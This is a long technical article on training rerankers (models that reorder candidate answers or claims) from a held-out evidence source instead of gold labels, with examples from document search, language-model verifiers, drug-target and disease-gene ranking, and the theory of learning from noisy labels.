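# Training a reranker on held-out evidence instead of gold labels

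## Rerankers, gold labels and held-out evidence

A reranker is a model that reorders a list of candidates, each a proposed answer or claim, so that the best come first. An earlier step, which usually takes less compute, proposes the candidates. The reranker then scores each one, and the user keeps the top one or the top few. Engineers usually train rerankers on gold labels, which are trusted records of whether each candidate is correct. Where no gold labels exist, they can instead withhold one source of evidence and train the model to predict, from the remaining evidence, whether the withheld source supports or refutes each candidate.

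This way of training has no standard name or founding paper. Its parts come from several fields that rarely cite each other: the theory of learning from labels that are sometimes wrong, weak supervision (training on easily obtained but noisy substitutes for labels), the statistics of medical tests that have no perfect reference test, and recent work on training language models without labels.

Document search is the most familiar use of rerankers. A reranker is too slow to run on every document in a large collection, so a faster program, the retriever, first selects a pool of plausible ones. Hugging Face's *Training and Finetuning Reranker Models with Sentence Transformers v4* (2025) gives an example with 10 queries and 500 documents. A retriever processes each text once, which takes 510 computations, while a reranker processes every query together with every document, which takes 5,000.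 The extra computation can improve accuracy. On 1,000 test questions in the same tutorial, reranking the retriever's output raised a standard ranking score from 59 to 70 out of 100. The score is higher when good answers are nearer the top of the list.

Sentence Transformers' *Rerankers* gives an example in which five candidate passages are scored against a question about how to obtain a teacher's certificate in Texas. A step-by-step list of the Texas requirements scores 0.97, and a more general passage about getting certified scores 0.86. A passage about licences in Washington state scores 0.005. One about child employment certificates in Texas, which shares several words with the question but doesn't answer it, scores 0.002.

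Rerankers also choose among a language model's answers. The language model samples several solutions to the same problem, and a reranker, usually called a verifier in this literature, picks one. *LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026) says that generation determines which solutions are available and verification determines which one is returned. The reranker can therefore pick a correct solution only if the model has sampled one. In *HSRM* (Li and Zhu, 2026), a small open model wrote eight solutions to each problem of a mathematics benchmark. At least one of the eight was correct for 87.1% of the problems, and the reranker picked a correct one for 56.8%. A better reranker could therefore gain up to about 30 percentage points without any improvement in the model that writes the solutions.

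### Training when gold labels exist

Training adjusts a model to lower its loss, a number that measures how badly the model's scores fit the labels. Two kinds of loss matter here, pointwise and pairwise. A pointwise loss is computed on one candidate at a time. The model outputs something like a probability that the candidate is correct, and the loss grows as that output moves away from the label (1 for correct, 0 for wrong). A pairwise loss is computed on a correct candidate and a wrong one for the same question, and it is small when the correct one scores well above the wrong one. It depends only on the gap between the two scores, so the scores don't have to be interpretable as probabilities.

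Li and Zhu used a pairwise loss. They sampled 64 solutions to each training problem, compared each final answer with the known one, and averaged the loss over all pairs of one correct and one wrong solution. The loss never compares two correct solutions, which is sensible, since there is no reason to prefer either. However, a problem whose 64 solutions are all correct or all wrong contributes nothing to training, whereas a pointwise loss would still use it.

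The word "gold" is used for several kinds of label. In document search it usually means that a person marked a passage as relevant to the question. *Pareto Optimal Code Generation* (2025), which trains a reranker for programs, counts a program as correct if it passes all its tests, though tests can miss a bug. *RE3RANK* (Yan, Murawaki and colleagues, 2026) calls all its labels gold, although the language model GPT-5.4 chose the relevant passages for 12,000 of its 38,000 training questions. Sentence Transformers uses the more careful term "silver" for labels that come from a model. It is more useful to define a gold label narrowly, as a trusted record of whether the candidate is correct, and to treat test results and other models' opinions as evidence about that. By this definition, many rerankers said to be trained on gold labels are already trained on evidence, whose quality nobody has examined.

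### Why gold labels may be missing

Sometimes the only obstacle to collecting gold labels is money and time. Alexander, Fröbe and Hendriksen (2025), in *WOWS-EVAL 2025*, looked for cheap automatic substitutes for human relevance judgments in an open index of the web, where judgments go out of date as documents appear, change and vanish. Two assessors judged 1,100 documents by hand, and the researchers then tested how closely each substitute's quality ranking of 500 simulated search results matched the ranking based on human judgments. The best substitute, a small language model that was already old at the time, reached a correlation of 0.427, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. A current model would probably do better, but checking this would again take human judgments.

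In other cases nobody knows the truth yet. Only a drug can ultimately show whether acting on a given gene would treat a given disease. The review *Translating genome-wide association studies at multiple scales* reports that developing a drug typically takes 10 to 15 years and costs more than US$2 billion, so these labels can't be collected by the thousand. About half of the drugs that fail do so because they do not work well enough. Other candidates, such as a long proof or a large program, may be too difficult for any available grader to follow, and a grade from someone who could not follow the argument is not a gold label, however confident the grader is.

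The last difficulty is easier to overlook because it arises where labels do exist: the cases with known answers may not be representative of all cases. *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* examined 1,147 proteins that drug developers had already targeted in human trials and that had genetic support for at least one disease. Development effort on these proteins favored diseases without genetic support over diseases with it by 17 to 1. A reranker trained on the outcomes of those trials would therefore be trained mostly on candidates that geneticists would not have proposed.

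A related bias affects the labels in *Genetic evidence informs the direction of therapeutic modulation in drug development* (Chen, Duffy and colleagues, 2025). Chen and colleagues wanted to predict whether a drug for a disease should raise or lower a gene's activity, and they took their labels from existing drugs. Of their 47,822 gene-disease pairs, 67% had drugs that inhibit the gene's product and 24% had drugs that activate it. They point out that activation is harder to achieve chemically. The labels therefore reflect what chemists can make as well as what patients need, and a model trained on them may favour inhibition partly because inhibitors are easier to make.

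### An early statement of the problem

*Unsupervised Evidence Integration* (Long, Varadan and colleagues, 2005) described both the scarcity and the bias of gold labels. Its candidates were claims that two particular proteins bind to each other. Biologists had enough confirmed cases to train a model in the ordinary way for yeast, but not for higher organisms. Where a curated database of confirmed cases did exist, it was likely to contain many conclusions from whichever laboratory technique was easiest and most popular, so a model trained on it would give that technique too much weight.

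Long and colleagues did without the labels and judged each source of evidence by how far the other sources support it, a method they call peer ranking. They had five sources for yeast: a high-throughput binding test, experiments that pull whole protein complexes out of the cell, whether cells tend to produce the two proteins under the same conditions, whether the proteins have similar functional annotations in public databases, and whether both are essential to the cell. The algorithm converts each source into a rough yes or no for each candidate and counts how often each pair of sources both give a yes. From those counts, it estimates how often each source gives a yes for true claims and for false ones. A source gets more weight in the final score when these two rates are far apart.

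This relies on the sources making unrelated mistakes once the truth about a candidate is fixed. Long and colleagues acknowledge that learning without labels would appear to be impossible if sources could agree to any large degree for some reason other than the truth. They add some safeguards against mild violations, and otherwise treat the assumption as reasonable for experiments that look for quite different signs of the same thing.

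They then ran the algorithm on 24.2 million pairs of yeast proteins. Gold labels existed for 2.7 million of the pairs, and they used these labels only to check the result. They measured it by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen true claim ranks above a randomly chosen false one.

| Method | AUC on yeast proteins |
|---|---|
| Peer ranking | 0.947 |
| Projection onto the direction of greatest variance | 0.862 |
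| Clustering into two groups (k-means) | 0.862 |
| Fitting a probability model by repeated estimation (EM) | 0.848 |

Peer ranking thus put a true claim below a false one about 5% of the time, compared with about 14% for its best rival. This difference is large and surprising for a method that had seen no labels, but there is some reason to discount it. The gold labels came from curated databases, the kind of record Long and colleagues had warned about, and one of the five sources was also a set of database annotations. If the databases and that source are biased in the same way, the check cannot detect it. The false claims in the check also paired proteins found in different parts of the cell, which may make them easier to reject than typical false claims.

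### Genes, disease and the direction of evidence

Drug discovery is a fuller example of the same situation. For a given disease, each candidate has the form "raising the activity of gene G raises the risk" or "raising the activity of gene G lowers the risk". An evidence source is anything that can support or refute a candidate. The four sources here are human genetics, cell experiments, drug trials and published text. A source's direction on a candidate is whether the source supports or refutes that candidate.

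The gene PCSK9 is an example of this working well. Its protein causes liver cells to destroy the receptors that remove LDL cholesterol from the blood. One candidate is "raising the activity of PCSK9 raises the risk of coronary heart disease".

Human genetics supports the candidate. As *The discovery of PCSK9 as a pivotal point* recounts, a French group linked overactive forms of the gene to inherited high cholesterol in 2003, and Helen Hobbs and colleagues later found that people with weakened or disabled forms have lifelong lower cholesterol and less heart disease. Cell experiments also support it. In *Functional impact of PCSK9 variants on LDL uptake*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) deleted the gene from a line of liver cancer cells, which then took up substantially more LDL. Uptake fell when they put overactive variants back in. Drug trials support the candidate by testing the reverse change,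 lowering the protein's activity. Antibodies against PCSK9 reduced LDL cholesterol by about 60%, and reduced the risk of cardiovascular disease by 15% in people already taking statins. Each of these findings also refutes the opposite candidate, that raising PCSK9 activity lowers the risk.

Published text is harder to use than the other sources. *Target–disease evidence* from Open Targets, a public database, collects all four kinds of evidence. For drugs and several of its genetic sources, it records whether the drug or variant increases or reduces the gene's function, and whether the effect on the disease is harmful or protective. For the literature, it records only that a gene and a disease occur in the same sentence, so "PCSK9 causes heart disease" and "PCSK9 does not cause heart disease" would count the same. A person or a language model has to work out what the sentence claims before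 text can serve as a source in the sense used here.

Most genes have much weaker genetic evidence than PCSK9. Of the 47,822 pairs that Chen and colleagues studied, only 541 had a genetic association that remained significant after a strict correction for the number of tests. Their model for predicting the direction of treatment from genetic evidence reached an average AUC of 0.59 over all pairs, where guessing gives 0.5. For the 1,075 pairs with the most complete genetic data, it reached 0.71. The typical candidate has little evidence, some of it contradictory, and if a reranker is useful at all, it is useful for candidates like these.

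For language models, the candidates are answers, and the sources are tests, documents and the judgments of other models. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) sets up such a case, in which several imperfect models score every answer and correct labels exist for only 5 to 10 question–answer pairs.

### Hiding one source

The reranker learns to predict whether one hidden source of evidence supports or refutes a candidate, using only the other sources. If the drug trials are held out, the input for each candidate is the genetics, the cell experiments and the text, with anything about the trials removed. The training target is whether the trials supported or refuted the candidate, so no one has to know which candidates are correct. After training, the model scores candidates that have never been tested in a trial and puts the ones it predicts a trial would support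 at the top of the list.

There is decent evidence that sources in this field carry information about one another. *ct-validation*, a software package for checking genetic evidence against trial outcomes, cites an estimate that a drug target with genetic support for a disease is about 2.6 times as likely to get from the first phase of human trials to approval. *Retrieve to Explain* (Patel, Brayne and colleagues, 2024) ranks drug targets from published text, and its model predicted later success in trials better than a genetics-based method widely used in industry. Both compare a ranking with trial outcomes after the ranking is made, whereas training on a held-out source uses that kind of comparison to train the model.

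A model that predicts the held-out source well might rank candidates by whether they are correct or by whether the sources tend to support them, and the training loss alone cannot distinguish the two. Suppose the cell experiments are visible and the published text is held out. Many papers report cell experiments, so if a gene behaves differently in a dish than in a patient, the papers repeat the experiments' mistake about the disease. The model can then predict the papers almost perfectly while ranking a false claim first. Drug trials can also be wrong, for example because they enrolled too few patients, but that kind of error has little to do with what happened in the dish. If the trials are held out instead, a model that has only the cell experiments, the genetics and the text has no obvious way to predict the error.

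## Turning held-out evidence into training labels

A held-out source works as a target only if the visible evidence doesn't already contain it in another form. The engineer therefore starts by listing the sources and where each one's data came from. Two sources belong in the same group if their data come from the same people or samples, if one copies from the other, or if the same laboratory or model produced both. The engineer then withholds a whole group at a time. In the drug example, papers that report the cell experiments belong with the experiments, and only text based on something else is a separate source.

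```
groups = sources, merged wherever they share an origin

for each group h:
    for each training candidate c:
        vote = direction of h on c       # support = 1, refute = 0, or silent
        if vote is silent: skip c
        x = evidence on c from the other groups
        remove from x anything that derives from h
        add (x, vote) to the training set for h
    model[h] = fit a reranker to that training set

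for each new candidate c:
    for each group h:
        score[h] = model[h](evidence on c, without h)
    final score of c = average of score[h], after rescaling
```

Each vote records the held-out source's direction on one candidate. When drug trials are held out, a candidate gets no label if no trial took place or if the trial was too small to detect a plausible effect. Turning a measurement into a direction often requires an assumption. In *CASCADE*, Bird (2026) checked a program that predicts which genes become more or less active in a tumor after the loss of a particular gene. Nobody runs that experiment in patients, so Bird looked at patients whose tumors carry extra copies of the gene and assumed that the effects would be in the opposite direction.

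With a pointwise loss, the model outputs a probability p that the held-out source supports the candidate. The loss is −log p if the source supports the candidate and −log(1 − p) if the source refutes it. The source may support more candidates for some diseases than for others, and the model can then lower its loss by learning which diseases those are, without getting better at ranking candidates within a disease. A pairwise loss avoids this problem by comparing two candidates for the same query, one that the source supports and one that it refutes. Such pairs can be scarce, as they were for Li and Zhu's math problems whose solutions were all correct or all wrong. In the drug example they are plentiful, because a source that supports one claim about a gene also refutes the opposite one.

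After training one model, the engineer puts the withheld group back, withholds the next group and trains another model. This wastes no evidence, because only the model that predicts trial results has to work without them. But the models' scores aren't directly comparable. Papers tend to report positive findings while many trials fail, so a model that predicts papers will usually give higher probabilities than one that predicts trials. Ranking the candidates within each query and averaging the ranks across models removes that difference. Each candidate's scores should also come from models trained on other candidates, because a large model can memorize the votes it has seen.

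### An existing version in genetics

A genome-wide association study (GWAS) compares the DNA of many people to find places in the genome where a variant is correlated with a disease or trait. Each place usually contains several genes, and the study doesn't show which of them affects the disease or trait. *Leveraging polygenic enrichments of gene features to predict genes underlying complex traits and diseases* (Weeks et al., 2023) introduced the polygenic priority score (PoPS) to choose among them. PoPS is trained in much the same way.

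The visible evidence in PoPS is what biologists know about each gene from other work. Tan and Samee (2026), in *Kernelized approach enables explainable gene prioritizations for complex traits*, count 57,543 features per gene, drawn from 77 datasets on gene activity, from databases of biological pathways and from a network of interacting proteins. The held-out evidence is the GWAS itself. A program called MAGMA turns it into one number per gene, which measures how strongly the gene is associated with the trait. This number is the training label, so training doesn't require a list of genes known to cause the trait. A regression learns to predict the label from the features of genes on all chromosomes but one, then scores the genes on the remaining chromosome. After repeating this for every chromosome, the user takes the highest-scoring gene at each place in the genome.

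PoPS leaves out a whole chromosome instead of single genes because people tend to inherit neighboring variants together. If one gene were in the training data and its neighbor in the test data, the training data would already contain part of the neighbor's association. Fine, Pers and colleagues point out in *Benchmarker* (2018) that association signals on different chromosomes don't correlate.

Fine and colleagues use the same rotation to compare existing methods. Each method gets the GWAS without one chromosome and ranks the genes on that chromosome, and the top 10% count as its choices. They pool the choices from all 22 non-sex chromosomes and estimate how much the variants in or near the chosen genes contribute to the trait's heritability, the share of its variation that comes from genetic differences. They prefer this to a gold standard of known disease genes, which favors well-studied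 biology and can penalize a method for finding something new. However, the rotation can't catch a mistake that runs through the whole study, such as a poor definition of the disease, because the training and test chromosomes come from the same study and are affected in the same way.

A high PoPS score can also come from questionable evidence. For the blood level of apolipoprotein B, a protein in the particles that carry cholesterol, the highest-scoring gene in the genome was *UBC*, which helps cells mark proteins for disposal. Tan and Samee rewrote the regression to show which training genes contributed most to a prediction. For *UBC*, these were genes such as *SUMO1* and *TP53*, which had strong associations in the GWAS but little known connection to apolipoprotein B. The score of a nearby gene, *SCARB1*, came from well-established lipid genes, and their version of the method ranks it above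 *UBC*. That version also did better than the default PoPS on 26 of 37 traits, measured by how often it picked the gene closest to the strongest variant, which is only a rough stand-in for the correct gene.

### Why the labels need a direction

MAGMA's number measures how strongly a gene is associated with a disease, but not the direction of the association. A gene whose activity causes the disease can get the same number as one whose activity protects against it. This is acceptable for finding genes worth studying, but someone designing a drug needs to know whether to raise or lower the gene's activity.

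The loss of direction does more damage when the target is agreement between sources. Suppose two sources are each right with probability r, whether the candidate is true or false, and their mistakes are independent. If the candidate is true, both support it with probability r² and both refute it with probability (1 − r)². If it is false, these two probabilities are swapped. The probability that the sources agree is therefore r² + (1 − r)² in either case, or 0.68 when r = 0.8, so agreement alone doesn't indicate whether the candidate is true.

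The next table compares three possible targets for r = 0.8. Each entry is the probability that a candidate gets a positive label.

| Training target | True candidate | False candidate |
|---|---|---|
| The held-out source supports the candidate | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| The two sources agree | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Both sources support the candidate | 0.64 | 0.04 |

In the PCSK9 example, the sources all support one claim and refute its opposite, so they agree about both. A reranker that scores candidates by predicted agreement would put both at the top.

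When the sources are less symmetrical, they can even agree more often on false candidates than on true ones. Suppose each source is cautious and supports 60% of true candidates and 10% of false ones. The two then agree on 0.36 + 0.16 = 52% of the true candidates and on 0.01 + 0.81 = 82% of the false ones. A reranker that learned to predict agreement would rank the false candidates first. Many scientific sources are cautious in this way because they report a positive finding only above a strict threshold.

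The single held-out vote is a safer training target than joint support, the last row of the table. If the vote's errors are unrelated to the input once correctness is fixed, ranking by the predicted vote amounts to ranking by correctness. Joint support separates true from false candidates more sharply, since positive labels are 16 times as common among true candidates as among false ones, compared with 4 times for the single vote. That advantage depends on the two sources making unrelated mistakes. If they always made the same ones, the probability of a positive label would go back to 0.80 for true candidates and 0.20 for false ones. Joint support also gives 36% of true candidates a negative label instead of 20%, and it leaves fewer labels because both sources must have a direction on the candidate. If one of the two sources is visible, the model can read half of the label off its input,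 and if both are hidden, the input loses another source.

Joint support is still useful for choosing candidates after training. Fine and colleagues ran one gene-ranking program with three sets of input data. The three versions explained similar amounts of heritability but chose quite different genes. On average, all three agreed on 374 genes per trait, while each chose 730 to 800 that neither of the others chose. Genes chosen by at least two versions contributed more heritability per variant than genes chosen by only one. This held for most traits, but not clearly for brain-related ones. All three versions use gene-activity data in some form, so they aren't independent sources, but the withheld chromosomes provided a check on data that none of them had used.

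The strong results in *G2DR* look much weaker once direction is taken into account. Muneeb and Ascher (2026) used genetic data from 733 UK Biobank volunteers, 53 of whom reported migraine. They ranked genes by their apparent link to migraine and looked up drugs that act on the top 200. About half of the top 100 drugs were on a reference list of drugs linked to migraine, roughly 15 times as many as expected by chance.

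They then asked whether each drug changes its gene's activity in the helpful direction. Of 4,861 gene–drug pairs, 549 did and 618 did the opposite, so slightly more than half of the pairs with a known direction were wrong. The databases did not establish a direction for the other 3,694 (76%). The exact split is unreliable because some of the database entries are doubtful (one pairs aspirin with a gene that has little to do with how aspirin mainly works). But a reranker trained on the first result alone would not have learned to rank a drug that treats migraine above one that makes it worse.

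### How much agreement to expect by chance

Two sources can often agree about direction even when neither is informative. If each supports 80% of all candidates regardless of the truth, they agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of them. Two unbiased sources that are each right 80% of the time also agree on 68%. An agreement rate therefore needs a baseline that accounts for how often each source gives each answer.

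Bird calculates such a baseline. For the cancer gene *MYC*, the program predicted whether each of about 50 other genes would become more or less active. The predictions matched the patient data for 90.0% of the genes in breast cancer, 72.0% in colon cancer and 85.7% in stomach cancer. Bird then drew 1,000 random sets of other genes, assigned them the same mix of "up" and "down" predictions, and counted the matches again. The match rates were within four percentage points of 50% for every cancer.

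Predicting the same direction for every gene in the original set was a harder baseline to beat than the random draws, lowering the match rate by only 14 to 29 points. In breast cancer, this constant guess would therefore still have matched at least 61% of the genes. The random draws show that the overall result isn't due to chance, but the constant guess is a better guide to how much the individual predictions add.

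For some other genes, the predictions matched far less often than the roughly 50% expected by chance. In breast cancer, the rate was 4.0% for *ESR1* and 0.0% for *GATA3*. So these directions are systematically reversed, either because the program is wrong or because extra copies of a gene don't always have the opposite effect of losing it. They would be worse than noise as training labels, because a reranker would learn to put the wrong candidates first. Reversing them once for each gene wouldn't work either, because the match rate for the same gene can differ between cancers. For *ERBB2*, it was 18.0% in breast cancer and 93.6% in stomach cancer.

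### Silent sources

Most sources don't address most candidates. Counting that silence as refutation yields more training data, but it is a serious mistake. Researchers have tested famous genes many times and obscure genes never, so nearly all the positive labels go to famous genes, and the model learns which genes are popular. The mistake is hard to notice because the model will also do well on any test labeled the same way.

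Tan and Samee checked the genes that PoPS chose for 18 diseases against a database of known links between genes and symptoms. The database contained 0% to 33% of the links, depending on the disease. The rest may be errors or discoveries, and a model trained to treat them all as refuted would learn to avoid discoveries. *ProDiGe* (2011), an earlier method for ranking disease genes, learns from known disease genes and treats all other genes as unlabelled.

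*G2DR* illustrates how much missing evidence can inflate a result. Muneeb and Ascher scored genes on one part of their data and tested whether the scores predicted which genes would be statistically significant in another part. Over all 34,355 genes, the AUC was 0.775. But 25,050 of them had no evidence in the first part and got a score of zero. The published counts imply that scoring every gene with any evidence 1 and the rest 0 would have given an AUC of about 0.771. Almost the whole result therefore comes from separating genes with evidence from genes without. Among the 9,305 genes with evidence, the AUC was 0.543, barely better than guessing.

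Muneeb and Ascher report both figures and explain the difference. They also correct for how many times each gene was tested, since some genes appeared in more of the databases and tissues. Dividing the number of positive results by the number of tests raised the AUC among genes with evidence to 0.566. Ranking these genes only by effect size raised it to 0.675.

A result that falls short of statistical significance should usually count as silent too, because significance depends heavily on the size of the study. In *REDE*, Angelakis (2026) compared tumors with healthy tissue from the same patients in nine cohorts covering pancreatic, breast and lung cancer. In a cohort of 148 breast cancer patients, 5,796 of 7,701 genes differed significantly. In another cohort, of 43 patients, 1,724 did under the same statistical rule. Most of the genes missing from the second list probably fell short because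 the cohort was smaller, so coding them as refuted would produce thousands of wrong labels.

Requiring a large effect makes the labels more reliable. Depending on the cancer, 15.5% to 39.5% of the genes that were significant in the first cohort were confirmed, in the same direction, in both other cohorts. Among genes whose activity at least doubled or halved, 50.1% to 84.3% were confirmed. An engineer can set such a threshold and leave everything below it unlabeled, but this produces fewer labels.

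Comparing opposite claims about the same gene offers some protection against popularity bias, because the gene's fame can't help the model choose between them. To rank different genes, however, the model still has to compare genes with very different amounts of evidence. Skipping candidates with no held-out evidence also doesn't make the remaining ones representative, and the cases with gold labels aren't representative either.

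### Leakage

Leakage occurs when the direction of the held-out source reaches the input by another route. The simplest case is a database that lists the answer. Researchers who rank disease genes have worked on this problem for two decades. *G2D* (2005) describes a program that looks for disease genes using published abstracts. Its developers tested it on a version of MEDLINE, a large database of biomedical papers, that excluded every paper matching the name of the disease, so the program had to infer the link from what was known about other diseases. The test in *Candidate gene prioritization with Endeavour* (2016) leaves out every database that explicitly contains the link to be predicted. *PhenoRank* (2018) removes one link at a time and then tries to recover it.

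Deleting the explicit record of a link between a gene and a disease may not be enough. *Dintor* (2015) describes "knowledge contamination", in which a paper reports such a link and curators later add its findings to a general database of gene functions. The new entry may reveal the link even if it doesn't mention the disease. To address this, *Dintor* used the data available in May 2010, when the links in the test were new.

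The inputs of PoPS include Gene Ontology and Reactome, the pathway databases that *Dintor* names as examples. Some of what PoPS predicts about a GWAS may therefore come from earlier GWAS results that curators added to these databases. *Evaluation of input data modality choices on functional gene embeddings* (2023) made a version of the PoPS features without the manually curated sources, keeping only measurements of gene activity. A reasonable check for any reranker with curated inputs would be to train it with and without them and compare the results.

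Shared data can leak in the same way. Bird's program uses a network of gene relationships that other researchers derived from patients in The Cancer Genome Atlas, and the main test used patients from the same collection. Bird therefore repeated the *MYC* test on a collection of breast cancers that was not used to build the network. The match rate was 87.2%, close to the original 90.0%, so shared patients explain little of the result. Muneeb and Ascher's drug predictions and reference list also drew on some of the same databases. After they removed the reference drugs that those databases supported, 43 of the top 100 drugs still matched, compared with about 50 before.

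Sometimes the input contains a clue about one candidate. Passigan and Kellis (2026), in *Hypothesis Generation and Semantic Attribution in Inverse Perturbation Modeling*, trained a model to identify which gene researchers had disabled in a cell from the resulting changes in gene activity. They then described a desired set of changes and asked it which gene to disable to produce them. If the request includes lower activity of gene X, the model can simply return X. It could have done this for 20 of its top 50 suggestions in a lung cancer cell line.

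To test for it, they removed each candidate's own change from the request and ran the model again. Two highly ranked genes, *PYGL* and *CCDC86*, lost their high ranks. Another gene, *TTK*, ranked second and third in two separately trained models, although the request never mentioned it. In existing experiments, disabling *TTK* also moved the other genes largely in the desired directions. The same check is easy to apply to a reranker by removing the piece of evidence most closely tied to the held-out source and seeing whether the candidate keeps its rank.

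Language models add a form of leakage that deleting a trial from the input cannot fix, because the model may have read about the trial during pretraining and can predict the result by remembering it. Its accuracy on well-known trials would then be no evidence of how well it predicts trials that have not happened yet. The engineer can again date the evidence, as in *Dintor*, and use only votes that appeared after the end of the model's training data. For slow sources like drug trials, this may leave very few votes. Replacing the names of genes and drugs with neutral codes is a partial alternative, though a model may still recognize a famous case from its details.

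### Withholding part of a study

Because independent sources are hard to find, researchers may split one study in two and use one part as the held-out source, as Muneeb and Ascher did. In each of five rounds, they divided their 733 volunteers into 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. The genes that were significant in the test parts served as the target. They called this "out-of-sample replication" in the preprint and "internal held-out replication" in the published version. The second term is more accurate because the test volunteers came from the same study.

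The test parts also have only about five migraine patients each. They produced 7,141 significant genes, while the training parts, eight times as large, produced 1,046. A real effect should be easier to find in the larger sample, so many of the 7,141 labels are probably noise. The genes from all five rounds were also pooled. With ordinary cross-validation, a volunteer in the test part of one round is in the training part of most others, so the two sets of genes don't come from entirely separate people.

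Even a large and clean split would test replication within one study, which is much easier to achieve than agreement between studies. Angelakis measured how often a gene's activity differed in the same direction in two sets of patients:

| Patients compared | Genes compared | Same direction |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate cohorts | All genes | 57.6–78.4% |
| Two separate cohorts | Significant in both | 85.6–98.7% |
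| Two halves of one cohort | Significant in both | Over 99.9% |

Among genes with clear evidence on both sides of a comparison, two halves of the same cohort disagreed on less than 0.1%, while two separate cohorts disagreed on between 1.3% and 14.4%. The halves shared their recruitment, laboratory and equipment, so they probably also shared many of their errors. A reranker that can see one half would learn to predict the other half almost perfectly, including its errors.

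Angelakis also tested whether splitting a cohort helps to find genes that hold up in other cohorts. It worked no better than picking the genes with the strongest evidence in the undivided cohort. Genes that were significant in the same direction in both halves held up in the other two cohorts at rates of 19.8% to 50.2%, depending on the cancer, compared with 19.9% to 50.5% for an equally long list of the genes with the strongest evidence. The split-half genes held up more often than the full list of significant genes because the split picked out strong signals, which the undivided data would also have identified.

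## What a model learns by predicting the held-out source

Two halves of one study share so many errors that a model can predict one from the other without learning much about the truth. The held-out source works best when its errors are unrelated to the visible evidence. A model trained on its votes then learns to rank by correctness, which can be proved in a few lines.

Let x be the visible evidence on a candidate, and let η(x) be the probability that a candidate with this evidence is correct. The held-out source supports a correct candidate with probability s and a wrong one with probability f. Conditional independence means that once we know whether a candidate is correct, x does not help predict whether the held-out source supports it. So s is the same for all correct candidates and f is the same for all wrong ones, whatever their visible evidence.

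A candidate with evidence x is correct with probability η(x), and the source then supports it with probability s. It is wrong with probability 1 − η(x), and the source then supports it with probability f. The overall probability of support, q(x), is the sum:

q(x) = s·η(x) + f·(1 − η(x)) = f + (s − f)·η(x)

The reranker learns to predict q. If s is greater than f, q rises whenever η rises, so sorting candidates by q puts them in the same order as sorting them by η. For a source with s = 0.8 and f = 0.3:

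| Visible evidence | Probability of being correct (η) | Probability of support (q) |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Mixed | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Weak | 0.20 | 0.40 |

This works even if s and f are unknown. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, prove a more general formula in which both rates can vary by candidate. They also note that the votes are useless if s equals f, because q then equals f whatever η is.

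### Ranking better than the source

The model can rank candidates better than the source whose votes it learned from. We can compare the two directly using AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct candidate scores above a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half.

The source in the example gives only two scores, support and refute. It ranks a correct candidate above an incorrect one when it supports the first and refutes the second, which has probability 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. It gives both the same score with probability 0.38, and ties count as half, so its AUC is 0.56 + 0.38/2 = 0.75. If the three kinds of evidence in the table are equally common, a model that has learned q exactly has an AUC of 0.81. The source's individual votes are often wrong, but the errors are random among candidates with the same evidence, so they average out over many votes.

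Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, tested this by flipping training labels at random and measuring the result on clean ones. In one setting they flipped 20% of the positive labels and 40% of the negative ones, which corresponds to s = 0.8 and f = 0.4. Used directly as a ranking, such labels would have an AUC of 0.70. A small neural network trained on them did far better:

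| Task | AUC, clean training labels | AUC, flipped training labels |
|---|---|---|
| Image regions (segment) | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Spam email (spambase) | 0.975 | 0.951 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.991 | 0.988 |

These are averages over 100 rounds of flipping. A random number generator chose which labels to flip, so conditional independence held by construction. The experiment confirms that the mathematics works with ordinary amounts of data, but not that real sources are conditionally independent.

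The argument also assumes a model flexible enough to represent q. Menon and colleagues (2016) cite a result by Philip Long and Rocco Servedio that a linear model trained with a common type of loss can end up close to guessing, even if every label has the same chance of being flipped. *Learning Only from Relevant Keywords and Unlabeled Documents* (2019) avoids this problem with pairwise losses whose penalties for score gaps of z and −z always add up to the same number. The average loss on noisy labels is then a linear function of the average loss on clean ones, so the same model minimizes both, even when the choice is limited to simple models. The problem matters less for a reranker built on a large language model, which is rarely too simple for the task.

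### Scores are not probabilities of correctness

The model's scores should lie between f and s. In the example, a candidate that is certainly wrong scores 0.30 and one that is certainly correct scores 0.80. A user who reads the scores as probabilities of correctness will overestimate bad candidates and underestimate good ones. A score of 0.5 corresponds to η = 0.4, so keeping every candidate that scores above 0.5 would include some that are more likely wrong than right. Candidates are more likely right than wrong only when they score above 0.55, halfway between f and s.

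Rearranging the formula gives the probability of correctness:

η(x) = (q(x) − f) / (s − f)

This requires s and f, and the scores alone do not determine them. The three scores in the first table fit very different accounts of the source equally well:

| Assumed rates | η, strong evidence (q = 0.75) | η, mixed evidence (q = 0.55) | η, weak evidence (q = 0.40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0.80, f = 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
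| s = 0.75, f = 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.00 |
| s = 0.30, f = 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

The first two rows differ in how certain the candidates are, but they give the same order. The last row reverses that order because its source has s below f, which means it supports wrong candidates more often than correct ones. The predictions Bird tested for *ESR1* and *GATA3* appear to do this. A model can learn to predict such a source very well, and it will then rank the candidates backwards. Flipping the output fixes this, as *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) notes, but discovering that the ranking is backwards requires either outside knowledge about the source or a few gold labels.

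Wang, Ning and Roth prove a general version of this in *Learnability with Indirect Supervision Signals* (2020). If the engineer assumes nothing about how a signal depends on the truth, a wrong label can predict the signal as well as the right one. They fix this by ruling out enough of the possible relationships that no two labels could produce the same distribution of signals. When the input fully determines correctness, knowing that s is at least 0.6 and f at most 0.4 would be enough here. These bounds aren't enough to recover exact probabilities, and estimating s and f without labels requires further assumptions. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (2026) adds that if error rates vary arbitrarily between candidates, the individual probabilities can't be recovered without additional structure.

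This matters for deciding whether the best candidate on a list is good enough to justify a trial, but not for picking that candidate.

The scores also depend on how the engineer combines votes. Suppose the held-out group contains three votes per candidate, each with s = 0.8 and f = 0.3, and their errors are independent. If the training label is the majority vote, it supports 90% of correct candidates and 22% of wrong ones. The candidate with strong evidence now scores 0.83 instead of 0.75, although its chance of being correct is still 0.90.

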